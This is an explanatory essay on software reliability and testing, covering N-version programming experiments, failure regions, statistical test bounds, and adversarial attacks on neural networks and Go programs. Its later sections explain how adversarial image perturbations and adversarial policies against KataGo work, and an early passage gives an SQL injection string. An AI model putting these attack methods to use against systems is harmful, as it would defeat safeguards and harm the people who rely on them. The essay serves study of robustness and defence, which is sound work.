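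More recent work deals with inputs that are not numbers. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, discuss SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste a user's input into a database query. If the user enters "3", the program returns the record of user 3. If an attacker adds a few characters and enters "3 OR 1 = 1", the program returns the whole table, the most it can return, because 1 always equals 1.

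They propose to measure distances between chosen properties of the data instead of the data itself. For this program, the properties could be the number of logical operators, such as OR, in the input and the number of records in the output. The attack raises the number of operators from 0 to 1 and the number of records from 1 to, say, a million, so the program breaks any bound smaller than about a million records per operator. Their proof system generalizes the earlier one for continuous programs. The approach partly answers Dijkstra, since people can often find a meaningful measure for a particular purpose. But somebody has to choose the right property for each program, and two programs that each satisfy such a bound may not satisfy one when combined, because the output property of the first has to be compatible with the input property of the second.

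### Random changes to a program's code

Dijkstra also meant changes to programs themselves, whose text is a string of bits like any other data. Several groups have measured how often a small change to a program does any damage.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made single random changes to the code of 22 programs, such as deleting an instruction, copying one to another place or swapping two. They changed only code that the programs' tests ran, since the tests could not have detected changes elsewhere. On average, 36.8 percent of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and the lowest figure was 21.2 percent.

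Weak tests could explain part of this. The share of variants that passed was 27 percent for small sorting programs with complete tests and 44 percent for ordinary software, whose tests ran well under half of the code. When the researchers tested one sorting program only for crashes, about 85 percent of its variants passed. But they also examined 35 sorting variants that had passed the proper tests, and all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter, and others did some unnecessary work.

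Langdon and Petke (2017) reported in *Software is Not Fragile* that, of the programs that still compiled after a single change, up to 89 percent ran without error, though a program that runs without error can still give a wrong answer. The blog post *Percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) describes later work in which researchers disturbed a running program, for instance by adding 1 to an intermediate result, and the output often stayed the same. It also cites a study by Cho in which more than 80 percent of bit-flips like those caused by radiation had no detectable effect.

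Discrete decisions help to explain this. If a program checks whether an aircraft is above 1,000 metres, it gives the same answer for 5,000 and 5,001, so an error of 1 metre disappears at that step. A continuous system would usually pass the error on, made smaller or larger. The check removes small errors at almost every other altitude, but at 1,000 metres its answer jumps, so a small error there can change the result.

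Errors may also go unnoticed because of how the tests are written. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) accepts that programs absorb errors on the way to the output, but abandons this as the explanation for the faults its own tests missed. It attributes them instead to tests in which the fault also changes the expected answer. For example, if a test calculates its expected answer with the same wrong constant as the program, the two will always agree.

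These experiments show that the drastic consequences Dijkstra described are possible but not typical. Learned networks seem similar, since most of the single-weight changes that affected a language model's answers in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models* (2024) had only weak effects. But the experiments do not make interpolation any safer, because nearly two thirds of the changes that Schulte and colleagues made caused a program to fail, and the harmless changes could not be used to predict which others would be harmless.

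A small change can also do more damage because the program keeps running. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two ways of inserting faults into OpenStack, a collection of programs for running cloud data centers. Broader faults written by language models more often stayed within one component or disrupted the whole system. Small changes made according to fixed rules more often left the software running and spread to another component, because inconsistent data had time to reach it. Similarly, the missing conversion in Patriot never stopped the computer, which ran for more than 100 hours while the error grew.

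## The launch-interceptor experiments and the limits of testing

Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same program as the active unit, so it shut down for the same reason. Engineers can try to avoid such shared failures by having several teams write separate programs for the same job, running them all, and using the answer most of them give. This technique is called N-version programming. If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

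Among other things, the Eastport Study Group wanted research on whether separate teams really make different mistakes. In July 1985, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, presented the results of a large experiment on this question.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe how 27 students each wrote a small missile-defense program from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar and works out which of 15 conditions hold, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, could consult any reference book but could not discuss the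 project with one another.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. It then ran a million more, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about once in 1,400 tests. But the failures tended to coincide. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times. Three or more would be expected to fail together less than once, but they did so 704 times. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a particular program from California failed on every one of those tests too.

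Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic. But the cosine hardly changes near zero. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ by only 0.0000015, so a program that ignores very small differences can treat the angles as equal. In another part of the problem, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, then seen from one of the points, the other two are either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, all on inputs where the first also failed.

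A spare pump guards well against wear, but a second program guards less well against design faults, even if a different team wrote it. Programs that vote on an answer all receive the same input, so if some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, the programs will tend to fail together on the hard ones.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that even a small tendency of this kind removes much of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and that none ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1 input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independent failures would coincide. (Physical redundancy can break down in the same way when the cause is the design. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode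 of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.)

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics complained mainly that the students had worked casually, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA project, six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Their own programs often failed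 together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The UCLA project had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. Its specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, and it dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that two failed programs do no harm unless they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe way to stop. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the two disagreed, the signals turned red. An aircraft that needs a steering command every fraction of a second can't safely stop when its programs disagree.

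The strongest support for the original finding came from a NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently, as reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Both experiments used small programs written by students, though, and Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied. Cai, Vouk and Michael Lyu, another of the original critics, later analyzed new data in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* and still called the subject debatable.

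Voting made failures much rarer in the experiment, although the results are sometimes taken as proof that it is useless. Groups of three programs failed about 4 times in 100,000 tests on average, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once in 900,000 tests. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a vote among all 27, or among any 17 of them, would have been right on all one million tests.

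In the 1980s, nobody could afford to write 17 versions of a real system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. This may work well for mistakes that only a minority of the versions make. But versions written by one model lack the variety of teachers and habits that the 27 students had. If the model misreads a sentence of the specification the same way more than half the time, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

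NASA now assumes that similar backups will share faults. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 to find where automation is most likely to fail. In related guidance, NASA recommends independent monitoring of critical automation and backups that are dissimilar, especially in their requirements and tests.

### The shape of failure regions

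The 27 programs were also useful for studying interpolation. A correct answer on one input might be evidence about neighboring inputs if the inputs on which a program fails form solid clusters, but not if they are scattered individually among the others.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study in which Knight and Paul Ammann mapped some of these failure regions. They took an input on which a program had failed, varied two of its coordinates over a fine grid while keeping the rest fixed, and marked every failure. The two regions they published contained no correct answers at the resolution of the grid, but one had about 40 billion times the area of the other. To map the smaller region, they needed grid points 0.000001 apart on a scale that ran from −40 to 40.

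They then tried to move the inputs out of the regions. After a failure, they shifted every radar point a small distance in a random direction and ran the same program again. For four of the seven faults they studied, a single retry with a shift of 0.001 removed almost all the failures. For the fault with the larger of the two mapped regions, 75 percent of the failures remained even after three retries with a shift of 0.1.

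This helps a system with noisy sensors, provided that something detects the first wrong answer, and the study assumed a perfect detector. But the failure regions that are easiest to escape are also the hardest for testers to find. If moving the input by 0.001 turns a failure into a correct answer, a tester who gets correct answers at that distance has no reason to suspect a failure in between.

Later studies found solid regions in other software. Janet Dunham and George Finelli ran a series of experiments for NASA, summarized in *Real-time software failure characterization* (1990). According to *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991), Dunham and Finelli mapped regions in the same way as Ammann and Knight and called them "error crystals". Peter Bishop examined 30 faults in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. His paper *The Variation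 of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (1993) reports that all 30 had connected regions, many long and angular.

Bishop also explains why this is likely. A typical fault, such as a wrong table entry or a misplaced boundary, affects a range of some value inside the program. If the program adds two inputs and mishandles any sum between 10 and 11, the failure region is a diagonal band across the graph of those inputs. Later steps may remove parts of the band, for example where a false alarm coincides with a real one and the output is right anyway. If the calculation before the fault is discontinuous, a single fault can produce several separate regions. Bishop concedes that his programs were fairly simple, and that many of the faults were large ones that developers had found early. The faults that survive until a program is in use are probably smaller.

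Solid regions do allow some interpolation. If a tester knew that every failure region contained a cube at least 1 unit wide, a grid of tests 1 unit apart would find every fault. The minimum width would serve the same purpose as the sensitivity bound of a steel beam. But like the bound, this width has to come from something other than the tests, and Ammann and Knight's smaller region shows how badly a guess could go wrong. A grid also becomes impractical with many inputs. Testing ten values for each of the 30 coordinates in one of their examples would take 10³⁰ tests.

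### Testing combinations of conditions

That last problem may be less serious than it looks, because many faults depend on only a few of a program's inputs. One of the faults Bishop studied caused a failure in about 1 random test in 10,000, but when he held the one or two inputs that mattered at their failing values, the program failed for every value of the others. A tester who finds the failing values for those inputs can give the rest any values and still expose the fault.

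Richard Kuhn, who analyzed the telephone outages, studied this question with his colleagues Wallace and Gallo. They examined failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. Most failures needed only one or two, and none needed more than about six. Their 2004 paper became the main empirical argument that a program with a huge number of states does not necessarily need a huge number of tests.

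For example, a program with three on-off settings can be set in eight ways, but four tests cover every combination of any two settings: all off, and each of the three cases with exactly two on. The reduction grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty settings have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two. Even random tests can efficiently cover every combination of any six. There are 38,760 ways to choose six settings out of 20, and each group of six has 64 possible combinations, so about 2.5 million cases need covering. But each test covers one combination from every group, and about 1,230 random tests have at least a 99 percent chance of covering all the cases.

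The accidents described so far fit the finding well, since none of them needed as many as six conditions. The Patriot and Ariane 5 failures each needed one, a long running time for Patriot and a high horizontal velocity for Ariane 5. The overdose in Yakima needed two, a turntable in the wrong position and a counter at zero. AT&T's collapse needed closely spaced messages from a switch that had just returned to service.

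They also show that the tester still has to think of the right conditions and choose the right values. Covering every pair of settings would not have saved Ariane 5 if the tests had used only Ariane 4's velocities. At Yakima the counter had 256 possible values and only one was dangerous, so a tester who tried "low", "medium" and "high" would probably have missed it. Timing matters in several of these cases, and testers may not think of it as an input. Research & Development World, a trade publication, overstated what this kind of testing can do when it wrote that companies can use a free toolkit for it to make sure that no combination of inputs causes a dangerous error.

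A collection of reported failures would also hardly ever include one that needs twelve conditions to coincide, even if programs contained many faults of that kind. If each condition holds a tenth of the time, independently of the others, six of them coincide once in a million inputs and twelve once in a trillion. This matters little for a web browser, which will probably never meet those conditions either, but it matters more for a system that has to be extremely reliable or has an adversary looking for its weaknesses.

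Programmers usually write a decision as a test of one or two conditions, so it makes sense that a program's failures also depend on only a few conditions. There is less reason to expect this of neural networks. A network that sorts photographs adds up small contributions from thousands of pixels, and its answer may depend on all of them together.

### The arithmetic of tests without a failure

Engineers can estimate how often a program will fail by choosing tests at random, with the same probabilities as in actual use, and counting the failures. They cannot get this rate from failure regions or combinations of conditions. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan applied this kind of random testing to safety-critical software in a 1990 paper.

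If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the tester can rule out, with 99 percent confidence, any p for which that chance is below 1 percent. The largest remaining p is about 4.6/n, because 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. To show with this confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, a tester therefore needs about 4,600 tests without a failure.

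This calculation does not depend on the number of states, so the same 4,600 tests are enough for a program with 2⁶⁴ possible inputs or for a learned network whose workings nobody understands. This is the best answer to the claim that programs have too many states to test, and it doesn't require interpolating between particular inputs.

Passing more tests lowers the upper bound on a program's failure rate only slowly. Passing the 200 tests that Knight and Leveson set their students shows only that a program fails on less than about 2.3 percent of inputs. The worst program failed on almost 1 percent and had about a 1 in 7 chance of passing. For the six programs that never failed in a million tests, the bound is 4.6 failures per million. Each test represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event happens every ten minutes, a million tests represent about 20 years of operation, and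 the bound is about 1 failure in 36,000 hours.

Commercial aircraft need far more than this. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable". Knight and Leveson report that in practice this means no more than one failure in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. To show this with 99 percent confidence, a test would have to run 4.6 times as long without a failure, which would take a thousand computers more than 500 years.

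Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and that redundancy did not solve the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would easily meet that target if their failures were independent. But showing that they are independent enough requires measuring how often they fail together, which would itself take billions of hours.

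In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who must decide whether to trust a system that has worked so far. Suppose this person starts with no reason to favor any failure rate over another, and the system then runs for a time t without failing. By Bayes's rule, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). After ten years without a failure, the chance of surviving one more year is 10/11, or about 91 percent, and the chance of surviving another ten is only 50 percent. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof about the program or long experience with very similar ones.

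All of these calculations treat each test, or each hour, as an independent draw from the same set of possibilities. Bishop's work shows that this can be misleading for a program that controls a machine. Sensor readings usually change only a little from one moment to the next, so a program that starts well away from a failure region may take a long time to reach it. In one of his simulations, the failure region filled a tenth of the input space. With completely random inputs, the program would run for nine cycles between failures on average. When each input could change by at most 3 percent of its range per cycle, a program that had already run for a long time without failing would run for more than 5,000 further cycles on average before it failed.

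A program can therefore run for a long time without failing and still contain a very large fault. Bishop points out that such a program is more likely to fail when conditions change quickly, as in an aborted landing, and that restarting it does little good if the inputs are still similar. He suggests testing with larger input changes than normal, which would make failures appear sooner. However, a step larger than the failure region may skip over it.

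### Why everything depends on the operational profile

A test record applies only to the operational profile used in the tests. Knight and Leveson took their profile from engineers at Boeing, who judged it realistic for a missile-defense program, but it may not have been realistic for an actual war.

Suppose landing software fails in 1 percent of aborted landings and never in any others. If pilots abort 1 landing in 1,000, the software fails once in 100,000 landings. At a foggy airport where they abort 1 in 20, the same software fails once in 2,000 landings, or fifty times as often.

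Engineers can allow for this if they know how the profile will change. If no type of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the tests, the failure probability can't rise by more than a factor of k, so the bound becomes 4.6k/n. At the foggy airport k is 50, so engineers need 50 times as many tests for the same assurance. But if the new conditions include inputs that never occurred in the tests, as Ariane 5's higher velocities had never occurred on Ariane 4, no value of k is large enough.

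In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor defends statistical testing against the complaint that failure probabilities can vary by orders of magnitude. He says the method assumes a fixed operational profile. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but in many systems engineers cannot keep the profile fixed.

Self-driving cars, which rely heavily on learned networks, illustrate the difficulty. American drivers are involved in roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 99 percent confidence that its software does at least as well, a company would need about 460 million miles without a fatal accident. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take more than nine years. Minor accidents are much more common, so the company could compare its rate of minor accidents with that of human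 drivers far sooner. But it would have to assume that software which avoids minor accidents also avoids fatal ones.

The company would also want to improve the software during those nine years, and strictly speaking, the count starts again after every change. With an ordinary program, engineers can sometimes argue that a repair affects only a few functions and that most of the earlier evidence still applies. But retraining a network adjusts weights that contribute to almost every answer, so the retrained network may make fewer mistakes on average but fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Developers of networks also tend to reuse the same test examples to choose among many versions. The chosen version's score may be partly due to luck on those examples, and the 4.6/n bound holds only for fresh ones.

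## Failures that ordinary tests miss in image classifiers and Go programs

Until 2013, researchers in computer vision mostly assumed that a network that labels a photograph correctly would also label nearly identical photographs correctly, much as an engineer trusts a beam at loads close to a tested one. A network's calculation is continuous apart from rounding, so two photographs that differ very little should get very similar scores. In this respect, a learned network ought to be easier to test than an ordinary program.

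### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption by searching for exceptions. They took a picture that a network labeled correctly, chose a wrong label, and used an optimization program to look for the smallest pixel change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every network and picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled every one an ostrich. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

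An adversarial input is one that someone found by searching for a failure. It is often very close to an input the system handles correctly, as these pictures were.

Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. When handwritten digits had so much random noise added that people could hardly read them, the classifier still labeled 51 percent correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced that to zero. A tester who tried random neighbors of a picture would therefore conclude that interpolation works, which is true for nearly all of those neighbors.

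A second network is not a dependable backup, because it can fail on the same inputs as the first. Szegedy and colleagues split their training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They altered test digits to mislead the first network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and gave the results to the second. It got 43 percent of them wrong, compared with 2.7 percent when the digits were altered by random noise of the same size. Like the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately, the two networks shared many failures. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that changes a network's label for most photographs and also works on other networks.

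Adversarial inputs to a continuous network form solid regions, as failures did in Bishop's reactor programs. If the wrong label leads by a clear margin on one picture, every picture close enough to it gets the wrong label too. Even so, a random step from an ordinary picture almost never lands in such a region. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be like the rational numbers, which are so rare that a random choice never hits one, although there is one arbitrarily close to every point. The comparison can't be exact, because the rational numbers don't form solid regions.

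### Many small shifts that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks' calculations were too regular, not too irregular as people had first suspected. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the products. It might report "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Such a classifier is linear, so it is as regular as a beam whose sag is proportional to its load. But the beam has one input, while the classifier has 150,528 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, because each pixel needs three numbers.

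Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the total for a photograph is 3, so the classifier reports "dog". An attacker lowers each number with a positive weight by one brightness level, or 1/255, and raises each number with a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift reduces the total by only 0.01 / 255, or about 0.00004, but all 150,528 together reduce it by about 5.9. The total falls to about −2.9, so the classifier reports "cat".

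If the attacker had chosen each shift's direction by coin toss, most of the shifts would have canceled out. The total would typically have changed by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail after a much smaller change chosen to mislead it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the shift that exactly reverses the total as twice the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the weights. Here that is 6 divided by 1,505, or almost exactly one brightness level.

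Networks with many layers are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. They tested the idea by treating a network as if it were linear. For each picture they calculated once which way to shift each pixel, and then shifted all of them by the same amount. One network got 89.4 percent of the resulting handwritten digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. (The shifts were a quarter of the range from black to white, so they were easy to see, but people could still read the digits.)

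Training on digits with random noise hardly helped, and the error rate stayed between 86 and 91 percent. Training on the altered digits, called adversarial training, cut the error rate to 17.9 percent. When the retrained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

The linear argument is probably not the whole explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also discusses the theory that networks rely on features that predict a picture's label well but that a slight change can destroy. It adds that, under the linear argument, pictures with more pixels should be more vulnerable, but this depends on the weights. If a network has four times as many inputs and its weights are half as large, the same shift in every input changes the total by only twice as much.

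### Estimating the sensitivity bound of a network

The linear classifier in the example is continuous and has an exact sensitivity bound. If each number in the picture changes by at most a given amount, the total changes by at most 1,505 times that amount. But this bound is too large for a tester to infer anything useful about similar pictures from testing one.

Szegedy and colleagues estimated the bound for each layer of AlexNet. They measured a change to a picture by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its individual numbers. The bounds for the eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, so none of these layers can magnify a change by more than 11 times. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network, leaving out the layers that adjust contrast. Changing a single number by one brightness level has a length of 1/255, and the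 bound allows that to move the network's scores by about 3,100, more than enough to reverse any answer.

The true sensitivity is much lower. A change could reach the product only if it were the one that the first layer magnifies most, the result were the one that the second layer magnifies most, and so on through all eight layers. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small enough bound would prove that no adversarial inputs exist, but that a large one does not prove that they do. They suggested penalizing large bounds during training. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that such bounds still tended to be very loose for networks flexible enough to be useful. A bound that applied only near one picture could be tighter, but nobody could compute it exactly for networks in general.

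### A guarantee from random noise

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem with a method called randomized smoothing, which needs no knowledge of what happens inside the network:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Report the most common label.

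Ammann and Knight's method of retrying a program with slightly shifted radar points required a way to detect that the first answer was wrong. Randomized smoothing instead takes a majority vote over a classifier's answers for many noisy copies of an image. There is also a proof that small enough changes to the image won't change the smoothed classifier's answer.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Suppose the network labels 99 percent of the copies "dog". If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the whole cloud of copies moves slightly, and most of the copies in the new cloud could just as well have come from the old one. The network can't mislabel half of the new cloud unless it already mislabeled more than 1 percent of the old one or the cloud has moved a long way. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, which gives a radius R within which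 no change can alter the reported label:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the share of copies with the most common label and p_B the share with the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so if p_A is 0.99, p_B is 0.01 and σ is 0.5, R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues note that the same result can be written as a sensitivity bound. If the score for "dog" is Φ⁻¹ of its share of the copies, the score can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of length, which is 2 here. The score starts at 2.326 and "dog" keeps its majority until the score reaches zero, so a change to the image must have a length of at least 1.16 to remove that majority. This is the same calculation as for the beam, and it holds for any network.

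A radius of 1.16 is not very large. It covers a shift of one brightness level in up to about 88,000 of the picture's 150,528 numbers. Shifting all of them by one level is a change of length 1.52, so the guarantee would not cover the change that turned "dog" into "cat" in the linear example. It would not cover a small sticker either, since turning a square of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white is a change of length about 17. The guarantee also means only that the label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong.

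Smoothing lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognize pictures through the noise. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With the noise that worked best for a radius of 0.5, the smoothed network labeled 67 percent of the photographs correctly, and 49 percent correctly with a guarantee of that radius. For a radius of 1 the figures were 57 and 37 percent, and for a radius of 3 they were 44 and 12 percent.

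The guarantee also takes a long time to compute. Nobody can calculate the shares p_A and p_B exactly, so the researchers estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph. At that speed, one second of video at 30 frames per second would take 55 minutes. Getting a label without a guarantee took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius, for the same reason that the number of tests limits what a clean test record can prove. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that fewer than about 7 in 100,000 noisy copies would get a different one. With σ at 0.5, that caps the radius at about 1.9, however stable the network really is.

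These measurements are from 2019, and newer hardware is faster, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes deep networks such as image classifiers as sensitive to adversarial attacks. Cohen and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks had broken many defenses that lacked a proof but seemed to work when they first appeared. They considered adversarial training the most successful of those that remained.

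### A Go program that lost to a weak opponent

Failures in programs that play the board game Go can't be blamed on immature technology or on an attacker's control of every pixel, as failures in image classifiers could reasonably be. The best Go programs play far better than any human, and an opponent can only make legal moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

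KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses those estimates to look ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

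KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to this opponent when using 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. More search helped, but KataGo uses the same network to evaluate every position it searches, so it can repeat the same mistake at every step.

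The opponent was a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beat KataGo because KataGo would form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring was in danger. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring, so this failure, unlike Patriot's clock error, gave almost no warning.

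One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, so the failure doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find. Human players have also used the same approach to beat several other leading Go programs, so the failure isn't limited to KataGo.

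KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practiced against it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Those years of play amounted to a long test, but the games were ordinary ones, in which large rings of this kind are rare.

### The defenses that followed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The retrained KataGo soon won almost every game against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and with a slightly different ring it won 47 percent of 400 games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits.

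In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense and two others by training new opponents against each. In the main tests, they allowed the defended program 65,536 visits per move.

Wu had kept adding positions, including some from the researchers' earlier attacks. A newly trained opponent still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo.

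For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, each against the latest version of the other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 percent of its games against it, with about a quarter as much training. A separate opponent with less than 5 percent of the defender's training won 81 percent of games when the defender was limited to 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

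The third defense tested whether the type of network was the cause. KataGo's network starts by combining information from neighboring points on the board, so it might have trouble with rings that stretch across the whole board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a newly trained opponent won 78 percent of games against it. The researchers now suspect that the cause is learning only from games against itself, though they haven't shown this.

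All three defenses helped somewhat by making successful attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and suggested that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

Later results are inconclusive. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed both kinds of layer in one network and reduced the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 percent, measured on 24 existing games. They did not train a new opponent against their network. Tseng and colleagues had found defenses that stopped old attacks completely but failed against new ones, so the improvement is encouraging but doesn't show that the network is safe.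 *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with programs that play the fighting game Street Fighter. A program trained to exploit the others eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Their defeats are less surprising because they had no record like KataGo's, but suggest that the problem isn't limited to Go.

### Averages and worst cases

Good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case, for both written programs and learned networks. The 4.6/n bound from random testing applies to KataGo only while its opponents play ordinary Go. An opponent who has found a failure that occurs in one ordinary game in a billion can cause it in every game, and no feasible number of random tests can rule that out. Attackers also trigger rare failures deliberately in written software, for example with SQL injection.

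Geometry may also help explain why a low error rate gives so little protection to networks with many inputs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for a simple artificial dataset. The limit depends on the error rate and applies to every possible classifier. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, wherever the errors are. Two random points are about 1.4 apart, so almost every point is close to an error. If errors become ten thousand times rarer, so that the classifier is wrong on only one point in a million, the limit only about doubles, to 0.21. Photographs don't lie on a sphere, so these numbers don't apply directly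 to image classifiers, but they show that adversarial inputs need not be a sign of bad engineering.

### Repairs without a faulty line

Engineers could correct AT&T's switches by removing one misplaced instruction, and AECL corrected the counter in Yakima by changing how the program set one variable. After such a repair, the program no longer fails in that way on any input. KataGo's developer had no such instruction to remove. He explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work on defenses. Rings vary in size, in the stones inside them, in the space those stones have, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Such positions are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has many separate weaknesses. He expects any one attacker to find one or two of them, more or less by chance, and to miss the rest.

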